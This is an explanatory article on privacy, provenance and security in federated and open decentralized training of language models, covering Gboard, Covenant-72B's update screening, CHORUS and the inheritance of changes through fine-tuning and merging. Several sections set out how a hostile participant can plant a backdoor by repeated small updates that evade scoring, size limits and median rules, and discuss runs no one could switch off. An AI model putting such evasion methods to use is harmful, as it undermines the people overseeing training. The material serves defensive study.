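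Gboard has since moved to a different design, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Phones upload encrypted training data, rather than updates, to servers with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can prove what software they are running. Before uploading, a phone checks a public log that lists every program allowed to use its data. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, releases decryption keys only to those programs. The models are then trained on the servers, and Google receives them with noise already added.

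| | Earlier system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| What phones send | Updates | Encrypted training data |
| Devices used for a Japanese model | 8.5 million, over 38 days | 17.8 million, collected in about six days |
| Training time for an English model | Two months | Three weeks |
| ρ for the English model | 0.641 | 0.215 |

In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new English model did about as well as the old one on typing speed and on how often users changed words. Much of the privacy gain comes from scheduling. Because the server has all the uploads before training starts, it can use each one equally often and space those uses as far apart as possible. In a comparison at 5,000 rounds, the old system used some devices up to eight times, while the new one used no device more than three times.

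This stretches the usual meaning of federated learning, since the raw data now leaves the phone. In 2024 Google proposed a definition based on people's control over their data rather than on where the computation happens. The new system also relies on the security of server chips, and researchers regularly find ways to extract information from protected hardware. To guard against this, *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a form of secure aggregation that runs inside the protected hardware and keeps individual data encrypted even there. Each phone needs to send only one message. Google is using it to measure how well Android's safety features work, not to train models.

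So far, the new Gboard system has trained models of up to 10 million weights. Federated training can handle larger language models, but with less developed privacy protection. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium and a Llama 3 model with a billion weights across several universities, which sent their weight changes to a cloud server. Training was stable over ordinary internet links, but the researchers list privacy and trust at this scale among the problems still to solve.

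### Why a harmful update is hard to trace

Suppose phone B, which holds 5, behaves as if it held 500. It subtracts the mask and sends 493. The server adds A's 10 and gets 503. That total may look wrong, but the server can't tell which phone is responsible, because an honest phone with a large mask could also have sent 493. Among thousands of phones, a smaller false value might go undetected.

An operator that can read the updates can reject any that are unusually large. *ByzSFL* (2025) notes that encryption complicates this check. *SAFELearning* (2021) makes the stronger claim that an attacker can submit any erroneous parameters, because secure aggregation completely hides each user's model. An attacker might use this to plant a backdoor. Clipping updates to a maximum size would limit the damage, but when Gboard used secure aggregation, the phones clipped their own updates before masking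 them, so a tampered phone could skip that step.

Google's earlier system also kept little that could identify a sender afterwards. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) explains that each phone sent a token that showed its software was genuine without identifying the phone. The service discarded the token and the phone's internet address before combining the updates, and it did not log individual updates. The design was meant to keep innocent users from being traced, but it also meant that if Google had found a month later that a model had learned something harmful, it could not have used these records to trace the phone responsible.

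### Checking an update without reading it

A device can prove that its hidden update is within permitted limits without revealing the update. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, do this with a fact from number theory: every whole number from zero upwards is the sum of four squares, and no negative number is. To show that a hidden value *x* is no larger than a limit *B*, in either direction, the device finds four whole numbers such that

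*B*² = *x*² + *a*₁² + *a*₂² + *a*₃² + *a*₄²

With a limit of 5 and a value of 3, the squares must add up to 25 − 9 = 16, so the numbers can be 4, 0, 0 and 0. With a value of 6, the squares would have to add up to −11, which is impossible. The device proves that it knows suitable numbers without revealing them. Another proof prevents it from cheating by using arithmetic that wraps around.

If a device's proof fails, Armadillo's server drops that device and continues, while some earlier systems had to abandon the whole round. Armadillo needs three exchanges between server and devices, compared with typically 9 to 13 for an earlier version that could also continue.

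The proofs require a lot of computation and data, though. For an update of about 1,000 values, a device needs roughly one second on a recent Apple laptop chip and sends 166 kilobytes. For about 16,000 values, it needs 15 seconds and sends 660 kilobytes, about 20 times the size of the unprotected values at 16 bits each. Even the smallest of the 2023 Gboard language models had 2.4 million weights, so if the time kept growing in proportion, each device would need over half an hour per round. Ma and colleagues designed the system for small models and consider large language models out of scope.

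A size limit also can't guarantee that an update is honest. With a limit of 5, a phone whose true value is 3 can still report −5. *SLVR* (2025) therefore adds a test of how each update affects the model's accuracy. Several parties compute jointly on the hidden updates and reject any whose size exceeds a multiple of the median. They also use data from other participants to compare each updated model's accuracy with that of the previous shared model. This could expose an update that makes the model worse in general, but probably not a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact.

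Other methods preserve some evidence of who sent an update. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), each device publishes and signs a commitment, a value that locks in its update without revealing it. If the device later agreed to reveal the update, an investigator could check that it was the one sent. An ordinary signature identifies the device, while a group signature shows only that the sender belongs to an approved group. With an added feature called controlled linkability, a group signature can also reveal when one member has submitted twice. This stops an attacker from having many submissions counted, but does not by itself identify the member responsible.

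In the new Gboard system, Google can see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, but not what they contain. An investigator could in principle use this information to narrow down the source of a harmful change, at least until the decryption keys expire. However, Daly and colleagues are considering ways to hide it too, because that would give users a stronger privacy guarantee with the same amount of noise.

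## How open training runs screen updates from strangers

When Gboard used secure aggregation, Google could not read any one phone's update, but it could check that the phone was running genuine software. In an open training run, everyone can read the updates, but they come from strangers who may have changed the software.

The best-documented example is Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights from the company Covenant AI. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues explain in *Covenant-72B* (2026) that the run was permissionless, meaning that anyone with suitable computers could join without approval. INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's model with 10 billion weights, also trained over the internet but accepted only approved contributors. Covenant's participants each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, a report on a rival project, puts the cost at about $50 an hour,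 which most people could not afford. Participants earned cryptocurrency through Bittensor, a network that pays people for AI work and keeps its accounts on a public ledger, or blockchain.

### One round of Covenant-72B

Each participant's group of chips is a peer. A round goes as follows:

1. Every peer starts from the same weights and trains for 30 steps, on about 12 million tokens, in a fixed window of 20 minutes.
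2. It computes its outer gradient, as in DiLoCo, and compresses it.
3. It uploads the result to its own storage space at Cloudflare, a cloud company, where all the other peers can read it.
4. A program called the validator scores the uploads and selects up to 20.
5. Every peer downloads the selected updates, averages them and applies the result, so all peers again hold the same weights.

A method called SparseLoCo compresses each update by dividing the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sending only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. At 32 bits per weight, the full block would take 131,072 bits, or about 146 times as much. For the whole model, compression reduces the message from about 288 gigabytes to about 2. As in SPICE, each peer stores what it did not send, then adds 95% of that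 to its next outer gradient.

Communication took 70 seconds per round on average, which left the chips training for about 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, whose model was one-seventh the size, spent 8.3 minutes communicating after every 38 minutes of training, so it trained for about 82% of the time. However, Lidin and colleagues give a download speed of at most 500 megabits per second. At that speed, downloading 20 updates of two gigabytes each would take more than ten minutes, so either the speed or the 70-second average is probably wrong.

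### How the validator scores an update

The validator uses a scoring system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced it with an earlier open run, which trained a model with 1.2 billion weights. Its main test measures how much an update would improve the model on a small random sample of training text:

score = *L*(*w*, *D*) − *L*(*w* − βΔ, *D*)

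*L* is the model's error, *w* the shared weights, *D* the sample and Δ the peer's outer gradient. The factor β sets how much of the update the validator applies in the test. It is smaller than the step size used in the real run because one peer's update is noisier than an average of many.

In the taxi model, suppose the shared weight is 1 and the test ride was one kilometre long and cost €3, so the error is 4. A peer submits an update that would raise the weight to 1.4. With β at 0.5, the validator tries a weight of 1.2, finds an error of 3.24 and scores the update 0.76. An update that would lower the weight to 0.6 scores −0.84, because the validator tries 0.8 and finds an error of 4.84.

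These scores vary a lot between rounds, even for a peer whose behavior doesn't change. The order of the peers within a round is more reliable, so Gauntlet ranks the peers it tested in that round and uses the ranking to adjust each one's long-term rating, much as chess federations rate players. In simulations, a peer that trained on 800,000 tokens per round soon outranked one that trained on 400,000, and a peer that had fallen three steps behind the others dropped in the rankings.

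A peer could also try to earn money for training it didn't do. It could copy someone else's update before the deadline, since uploads are public, or register twice and submit the same work under both names. To detect this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of text in every round. The validator runs the test once on that portion and once on other text, then compares the scores. If an update lowers the error by 0.010 on the assigned text and by 0.008 elsewhere, the peer probably did the work. A copied update was trained on another peer's portion, so it does not consistently score better on the copier's. The validator keeps a running average of these comparisons and multiplies it by the peer's rating. A copier's average stays near zero, so its final score stays low even if the copied update is good.

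Checks that need less computation cover more of the peers. The validator checks whether an update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the peer's weights with its own to see whether the peer is still in sync. Each failure multiplies the running average by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut it to less than a quarter of its previous value.

This screening depends on every peer starting the round with the same weights. In an earlier version, Lidin and colleagues let the peers' copies of the model drift apart somewhat. They then found it hard to tell whether a poor score came from a poor update or only from a difference between the peer's model and the validator's. Gossip methods, in which the copies never fully match, would make screening harder.

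The tests also don't cover every update. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, the validator could measure the effect of only 5 updates per round, but 15 went into the average, so most were accepted based on their senders' past ratings. Covenant's validator also tested only some of the peers in each round. A participant could behave well for weeks and then send a harmful update in a round when nobody tested its work.

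### Who took part and how good the model is

On average, 24.4 peers submitted an update in each round of the Covenant run, and the validator selected 16.9 of them. It could select up to 20, so it seems to have rejected some updates even when it had room for them. A rejected peer may have been hostile, but it may also have had faulty hardware or been lazy.

Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants over the whole run, based on identities on the Bittensor network. The figure is a minimum because an identity can change owner, and two people who used the same one in turn count as one participant. The number of separate people or companies could still be below 70, because one operator can hold several identities. The public record can therefore link an update to an identity and a time, but not necessarily to a person.

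The table compares the finished model with INTELLECT-1 and with two models trained in ordinary data centres, Meta's Llama 2 70B and LLM360's K2. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B | K2 | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 72 billion | 70 billion | 65 billion | 10 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1 trillion |
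| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
| Pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as the two data-centre models, but this is not a controlled comparison because the developers used different data and training recipes. Llama 2 dates from 2023. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as likely to have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but a little old-fashioned by 2026 standards.

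The results are good evidence that a company can accept updates from strangers and still get a competent model, but much weaker evidence that the screening would stop an attack, since a model with hidden harmful behaviour could get the same scores. Covenant AI made the chat version itself, by training the finished model on another 14.8 billion tokens outside the open run.

### How a harmful update survives averaging

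Averaging gives some protection by itself. Suppose an attacker wants to move one weight by 0.1 and submits that change, while 19 other peers leave the weight alone. The average moves it by only 0.005. But if nothing limits the size of an update, the attacker can submit a change of 2 and get the full 0.1.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues showed in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020) that a single participant can enlarge its update enough to survive the averaging and replace the shared model with its own version. In their experiments, that version contained a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An image classifier gave the attacker's label to pictures with certain features, and a word predictor finished certain sentences with the attacker's word. Both models worked normally on other inputs.

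Limiting the size of updates restores the dilution. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, the peers scaled every update to the same length before averaging. Covenant scales updates relative to the median length in the round. If most updates have a length of about 1 and the attacker's has a length of 20, scaling divides the attacker's update by 20, and the weight again moves by only 0.005. One attacker can do little to raise the median length, because the median depends on the updates in the middle of the range.

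The attacker can still repeat the small change. Twenty rounds at 0.005 add up to 0.1, and the Covenant run lasted roughly 5,000 rounds, assuming its average number of contributors in each. Honest peers' training counteracts changes that make the model worse on their text. If the trigger never appears in that text, their training doesn't correct the backdoor directly, though later training may gradually remove it by accident.

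Gauntlet's main test has the same weakness, because it also measures error on ordinary text. An attacker could do its assigned work honestly and add a backdoor to the same update, which might then pass both comparisons. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that typical tests can miss a backdoor because the bad behaviour appears only under specific conditions. Its main finding is that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned examples however large the model. The paper studies poisoned training data rather than updates from separate peers, but its finding is a reason not to assume that a small share of the training is harmless.

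### Medians and distances

Another defence is to replace the average with a rule that ignores extreme values. Long (2024) reviews this research in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* and cites a 2017 proof by Blanchard and colleagues that no simple weighted average can withstand even one participant who can send arbitrarily large values.

Suppose five taxi learners report changes of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 10, and the last is an attack. The average is 2.4, but the median, the middle value in order of size, is 0.5. In a model with many weights, the server can take the median for each weight separately.

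Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule based on distance instead. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, then keeps the update with the lowest score. With five updates and at most one attacker, the rule uses the two nearest neighbours. An update of 0.5 with neighbours at distances of 0 and 0.1 scores 0.01. The attacker's update of 10 has neighbours at distances of 9.4 and 9.5, so it scores about 179. The rule keeps 0.5. Unlike a median taken weight by weight, the result is always an update that somebody sent, but the rule discards the other learners' work from that round. Later versions average several of the lowest-scoring updates.

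Both rules assume that honest participants outnumber attackers and that honest updates resemble one another. If three of the five learners are hostile and all submit 10, the median is 10. If the fifth learner is honest but works in a more expensive city, its change might be 2. The average would then be 0.8, but the median is still 0.5, so the model learns nothing from that city. This is a serious drawback in federated learning, where developers often want the model to learn from people with unusual data. It matters less in a run like Covenant's, where the organisers give everyone similar text.

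Covenant's compression creates another problem for medians. Each peer sends changes for only 64 of every 4,096 weights and in effect sends zero for the rest. The median for a weight is therefore zero unless more than half of the selected peers send a change for it. Taking the median directly would discard most of what the peers had learned.

Long adds that excluding outliers slows training, and that researchers have devised attacks that make a model useless even when the rule has a mathematical guarantee. An attacker can do this by staying within the normal spread of honest updates and pushing slightly in the same direction each time. One of the more general guarantees he cites covers at most 9.09% hostile participants, which allows for only one hostile participant among 20. Lidin and colleagues considered the more sophisticated rules too slow or too resource-intensive for their run, and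 relied on scoring and size limits.

### A test on language models

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) tested how far one hostile participant could spread a backdoor and whether the others could stop it. It simulated 16 organisations fine-tuning language models with seven or eight billion weights. Each organisation trained an adapter on its own data. After each round, it exchanged adapters with three neighbours, without a central server, and averaged theirs with its own.

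The attacker taught its adapter to refuse any request that contained a particular trigger word. The honest organisations never trained on such examples, but after 24 rounds the attacker's direct neighbours refused an average of 48% to 63% of requests containing the word, depending on the model and the data. The worst-affected organisation refused 78%, compared with about 5% when there was no attacker.

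In the setting the team followed round by round, refusals barely changed for the first ten or twelve rounds, then rose steeply. An organisation whose model tested clean in round ten could have had a badly compromised one by round twenty.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a run like Covenant's. Each neighbour averaged only four adapters, so the attacker's share was a quarter rather than one-twentieth. The attacker also discarded the adapters it received, so nothing diluted the backdoor in its own copy.

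The team's defence, CHORUS, uses two tests of an adapter's behaviour rather than inspecting its weights. In the first, the receiving organisation makes up a trigger, shows the adapter an example in which a request with that trigger is refused, and then sends another request with the same trigger. An adapter that already contains a refusal backdoor copies the example much more readily than a clean one, even though the backdoor's own trigger is different. All the organisations that received the adapter run this test and vote on whether to reject it.

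The second test checks whether the adapter has memorised a sentence. The receiver collects phrases that the adapter tends to produce, then measures how much more likely each phrase becomes when the prompt contains an example of it. The example makes the attacker's refusal sentence much more likely in a clean adapter, where it starts out unlikely, but changes little in a backdoored adapter, where it is already likely. The receiver runs the same comparison on its own adapter to avoid rejecting a neighbour's adapter for having learned a common phrase.

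Each test caught a little over 90% of the attacker's adapters in the setting where the researchers tried them separately. Together, the tests caught all of the attacker's adapters in every setting. Refusals among the attacker's neighbours fell to at most 2.2%, and CHORUS rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. CHORUS needs few extra messages, but it made each run three to four times slower.

Biswas and colleagues also tried an existing filter, AlignIns, which looks for adapters whose numbers differ from the rest. It rejected 34% to 37% of honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. The honest rejections were partly due to how they adapted the filter, which made every organisation reject one adapter per round. Of the 15 honest organisations, 12 had no attacker among their neighbours, so they could only reject honest adapters. The missed attacks are more informative, because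 the organisations' data differed so much that honest adapters could differ more from the rest than the attacker's did.

CHORUS checks only for refusals, and its first test relies on a list of phrases such as "I cannot". Detecting a backdoor that made a model write insecure code would require other tests. Like the median, CHORUS also requires most of the organisations around each participant to be honest.

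### How large open runs have become

In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimated that the largest completed training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used for leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² arithmetic operations, estimated at six operations per weight per token. The same method gives about 4.8 × 10²³ for Covenant-72B, or eight times as much.

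These runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest conventional runs. If both rates continued, open runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers that unlikely this decade because it doubts that the projects can gather enough chips, though it thinks the methods could work at that scale. It estimates that today's largest networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, basing the low end on Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, and the high end on Bitcoin.

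Long, who works at Pluralis Research, a startup that builds such networks, is far more optimistic. He also cites Bitcoin, but his comparison is of electricity use. Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw about 0.24 gigawatts. Epoch AI instead compares cost, and values the Bitcoin network's equipment at about $30 billion, roughly the price of a single one-gigawatt AI data centre. Cost is the better guide because mining machines cannot train a language model, so participants would have to buy AI chips.

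Three other projects have exceeded Covenant-72B in weights or machines, or promised to:

- **Orion-100B** has 100 billion weights. The company Macrocosmos trained it in 2026 on 48 rented chips in five American data centres and stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, so it used roughly 700 times less computation than Covenant-72B. Strangers could not join.
- **Pluralis's open run** had many more machines. Pluralis trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips.
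- **Teutonic** replaced Covenant's project on Bittensor in April 2026. Participants submit whole models instead of updates, and TAO Daily's *teutonic is live* reports that the validators give the prize to whichever has the lowest error on 10,000 samples. The organiser promised a model with a trillion weights. One that the competition has produced, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has 10 billion.

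Orion-100B divides the model itself, so each machine holds only a few layers. This lets people take part with one chip instead of eight, but it makes updates harder to screen. A validator cannot measure how a few layers affect the model's error without running all the others, and Long notes that the less computationally demanding rules for resisting hostile updates do not carry over to divided models. Cruz reports that Macrocosmos first launched its system in June 2025 as an open run for a model with 15 billion weights, and that the run failed almost immediately because of technical overload and attacks. The company plans to readmit strangers later.

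### Whether anyone could stop such a run

If a company's model turns out to be dangerous, the company can switch off its servers. Long worries that nobody could switch off a model that belongs to thousands of paid participants, a risk he calls the No-Off Problem. The model would keep working as long as enough machines stayed online to hold one complete copy. Participants who left would give up income, and new ones would have a reason to replace them. He considers this the most serious long-term risk of the approach he advocates, which he calls Protocol Learning.

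He nevertheless argues that Protocol Learning would lower the overall risk from advanced AI. Companies would have less reason to race if the largest models required cooperation, and smaller countries could share ownership of a model they could not afford to train. The data and methods would be public, which he says would remove the risk of hidden poisoning altogether. And because no participant could obtain all the weights, nobody could take the model and strip out its safety training.

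The claim about poisoning is too strong, because a public recipe doesn't show whether participants followed it. Lidin and colleagues could not measure how much data each peer had processed, and the attacker in the CHORUS experiment took part in every exchange like any other member.

The claim about withholding the weights has more support. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to divide a model among participants and keep changing the pieces so that old and new ones do not fit together. In the two-weight taxi model, one participant might hold a weight of 3 and the next a weight of 4, for a price of €12 per kilometre. Later the first weight is doubled to 6 and the second is halved to 2, so the price is still €12. Someone who copied the old 3, left, and rejoined to copy the new 2 would have a model that predicts €6. The real method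 uses random matrices instead of the factor of 2. Repairing a mismatched copy took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train the model from scratch. The tests used models with about half a billion and one billion weights, and the method assumes that no attacker controls more than a small share of the machines.

Keeping the weights inside the network would prevent private copies, but it would not help outsiders shut the network down. As an emergency measure, Long suggests joining the run repeatedly and sending bad updates until the model breaks. This would be expensive and would work only if the screening were imperfect. Better defences against saboteurs would also make it harder for a government to stop a dangerous run this way.

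Kryś and colleagues also worry that a network with no central operator might be hard to stop. They point out that even a model with public weights needs specialised chips to run at scale, and that most of those are in data centres where a government can intervene. Such a network might make that kind of intervention impossible. They also warn that training methods that need little communication could help developers split up a run to avoid legal thresholds based on computing power.

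Others think the concern is premature. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a leading model, even across many sites, so governments can keep track of them. Their argument mainly concerns companies that spread a run across their own data centres. For open networks, the best reassurance at present is that they have little computing power.

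Existing runs also have more central control than the word "permissionless" suggests. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, the validator with the most money at stake supplied the official checkpoints and the list of selected peers, and every update passed through a cloud provider. Covenant's run likewise relied on a validator and on Cloudflare, either of which could have interrupted the training.

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 in a public dispute over how much control one person had over the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of secretly controlling the network and of suspending payments to Covenant's projects. Steeves denied that he could suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Covenant-72B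 could not be recalled after the departure, because the company had already released the weights under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify them.

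## How fine-tuned, adapted and merged models inherit changes

Training a large language model from scratch costs more than most developers can afford, so many modify weights that someone else has released. The original is the base model and the result is a derived model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights and is then trained further, merged or quantised, which means its weights are rounded to fewer bits to save memory. Copying only a model's design or code does not count.

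### Fine-tunes and adapters

A fine-tuned model is its base plus a difference:

*w*(fine-tuned) = *w*(base) + *d*

Suppose a taxi model has a weight of 1, and a developer in a city where rides cost €3 per kilometre trains it further until the weight is 3. Anyone who has both files can subtract the old weight from the new one to find the change, +2. A DiLoCo learner does the same subtraction with the sign reversed, and the result goes back into the shared model. A fine-tuned model inherits what the base had learned, but its own changes usually don't go back into the base.

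A full fine-tune can change every weight, so the developer has to store a second file as large as the first. For a trillion-weight model, that means another two terabytes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. The bulk of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix *W* as it is and trains two thin ones, *B* and *A*, whose product is the difference:

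*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. *B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns, where *r* is the adapter's rank. At rank 8, *A* and *B* together hold 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many as *W*.

This saving limits the changes an adapter can make, as a three-by-three matrix shows. Let *B* be the column (1, 2, 3) and *A* the row (0.1, 0, 0.2). Their product has the rows (0.1, 0, 0.2), (0.2, 0, 0.4) and (0.3, 0, 0.6). Six numbers determine all nine changes, but every row is a multiple of the same pattern, *A*. A rank-8 adapter can combine eight patterns, which is often enough for a narrow task but may be too few for a broad one.

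Adapters have become the normal way to customise some kinds of model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early image generator, used adapters. For newer models such as the image generator Flux and Meta's Llama 3, developers overwhelmingly chose them.

For tracing provenance, a separate adapter file is about the best form a derived model can take, because it contains only what the fine-tuner added. But the fine-tuner can also add the adapter's update *BA* to the base weights *W* and publish only the sum. Nobody can then isolate the change without knowing which base weights to subtract.

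### Merging

Because fine-tunes of one base are all differences from the same starting point, a developer can combine them without any further training. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, give the rule for a common method called task arithmetic:

*W* = *B* + Σᵢ λᵢ (*W*ᵢ − *B*)

Here *B* is the base model's weights (not the LoRA matrix), *W*ᵢ is the weights of fine-tune *i*, and λᵢ sets how much of that fine-tune's difference from the base is added to the merged model. Suppose the base has two weights, both 1. A fine-tune for medical questions changes them to (1.4, 1), and one for legal questions changes them to (1, 0.8). If both λs are 1, the merged model has weights (1.4, 0.8) and keeps both changes in full. If both are ½, the merged model is the average of the two fine-tunes, (1.2, 0.9), and keeps half of each change.

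The formula needs matrices of the same shape, and in practice the models must also share a base, for the reason shown earlier with the two-weight taxi model. Bin Adil and Aamir use cosine similarity to measure how alike two sets of weights are, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Models that people merge typically score 0.99 or more against each other, but a compressed copy of the language model Mistral-7B scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

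Two models fine-tuned from the same base in separate training runs change its weights in nearly unrelated directions. This is much of why merging works, because such changes disturb each other little. They can still conflict at individual weights, which researchers call interference. Suppose three fine-tunes change one weight by +0.6, +0.4 and −0.4. The average is +0.2, which is too small for the first two and has the wrong sign for the third.

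When fine-tuned models being merged have changed the same weight in opposite directions, a method called TIES keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total and averages them. For example, if two positive changes add up to 1.0 and the negative ones total 0.4 in size, TIES averages the two positive ones, for a change of +0.5. Another method, DARE, deletes changes at random and enlarges those that remain. If it deletes half and doubles the rest, each fine-tuned model's total contribution stays about the same on average, but fewer changes from different models affect the same weight.

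Both methods make it harder to tell what each parent contributed to a merged model. A parent truthfully listed at 30% may have contributed nothing to a particular weight, because its change was outvoted there or because DARE randomly deleted it.

Horwitz and colleagues found that merging is about 35 times more common among language models than in computer vision. They also found that merged language models had 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by downloads of their descendants, though this may be because better developers do more merging. A merged model has several parents, each of which may itself be a merge, so it can inherit a flaw by more than one route.

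### The public family tree

The company Hugging Face hosts most public models on its website for free download. The site had more than 2 million model repositories in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026) and 2.9 million in July 2026 (Bin Adil and Aamir). A model's page has a field for its base model, but filling it in is optional and nobody checks the entry.

Bin Adil and Aamir also write that over 60% of these models document no parent, citing Horwitz and colleagues. Horwitz and colleagues actually wrote in 2025 that over 60% of models had no documentation at all and that fewer than 30% named a parent. By those figures, more than 70% named no parent, although some of them had none because their developers trained them from scratch.

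Even the 60% figure is doubtful. Elsewhere in the same paper, Horwitz and colleagues write that "over 50%" of models have no model card, the standard description page. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) requested the card of each of 1.86 million models and found one for 67%, so only a third had none. Their count looks more reliable, but it doesn't measure the quality of the cards, the shortest of which was 11 characters long.

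The data also show that records become less complete from one generation of models to the next. Where both parent and child had a model card, the child's was about half as long, and about 30% of derived models had cards with wording that marks automatically generated text. The licence changed in 15% of some 320,000 parent-child links, usually to looser terms. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derived model to include a copy of the Gemma agreement. Developers who replaced that licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which requires a copy of that agreement.

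Some of these family lines are nearly 40 generations deep. IBM's Granite 3.1 is a more ordinary example, with 146 recorded descendants over five generations. It had 18 direct children, of which 13 were quantised copies and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes had children. Laufer and colleagues could count only the links that developers had declared, so the true families are larger than recorded.

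Nobody knows exactly how many models are derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Hugging Face counted 151,448 in a 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, with roughly 180 to 210 more each day, compared with 82,506 derived from Google's models. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. There is no agreed list of these models, so if someone found a serious flaw in Qwen, it would be unclear whom to warn.

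### What descendants inherit

In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether a child model keeps what its parent learned. They built 25 small family trees from three base models and seven tasks, making each child by fine-tuning its parent on one more task. They then measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers in every task's training examples.

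Fine-tuning a model on a task raised this probability, and the increase carried over to its child models, even though they were trained on a different task. From these probabilities alone, the team identified a model's true parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% by guessing in a seven-model tree.

The tasks in that experiment were harmless, but a model picks up harmful behaviour through the same kind of training.

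**Adversarial prompts** are texts that an attacker has optimised to make a model do something it should refuse. Ogawa and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Tan and colleagues that prompts optimised on a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts optimised on unrelated models do. This matters most for companies that fine-tune a public model and keep the result private, because an attacker who can't download the private model can still optimise prompts on the public one.

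The merging formula suggests, roughly, that a flaw such as a backdoor is worse in a shared base model than in one of the fine-tunes being merged. Suppose a backdoor adds 0.3 to one weight. If it is in the base and the fine-tunes haven't changed it, every merge of those fine-tunes gets the full +0.3, because the merge includes all of *B*. If only one fine-tune has the backdoor and that fine-tune's λ is ½, the merged model gets +0.15.

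A backdoor's effect does not grow in proportion to how much of the change a model inherits, however. In the CHORUS experiment, the backdoor barely showed at first and then strengthened quickly. A merged model with a diluted backdoor may therefore pass a test but fail it after one more merge.

Knowing the parent model also makes it easier to detect a backdoor. Ogawa and colleagues cite a detection method by Zhong and Raghunathan (2026) that compares a model with its base and works less well without the base's weights.

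**Safety training.** Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, so this too is a difference from an earlier checkpoint. A model fine-tuned from that earlier checkpoint doesn't inherit the difference. Merging a safety-trained model at λ = ½ with a sibling that lacks safety training keeps half the difference. Fine-tuning the safety-trained model on a subject such as tax law may accidentally weaken its refusals, because the examples contain few dangerous requests and give the model little practice at refusing them.

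Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals yet leave a backdoor intact, even though ordinary fine-tuning data contain no examples of either. There is no general rule for which behavior survives. Further training can weaken any behavior missing from its data, and how much depends on which weights change. The parent model's test results, good or bad, therefore can't safely be assumed to hold for the fine-tuned model.

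### Why a correction does not reach existing copies

Suppose the developer of the taxi model discovers an error in the original price data and corrects the base model's weight from 1 to 1.5. The fine-tuned model for the expensive city still has a weight of 3, because it is a separate file on somebody else's computer and isn't updated when the base model is.

Using an adapter does not necessarily avoid this problem. Its owner can attach the old difference of +2 to the new base, but the result is 3.5, while a ride in that city costs €3. Part of the +2 compensated for the old base's error, so the error is now corrected twice. In a large model, the correction and the fine-tuning may affect mostly different weights, so the combination could work well, but someone still has to test it.

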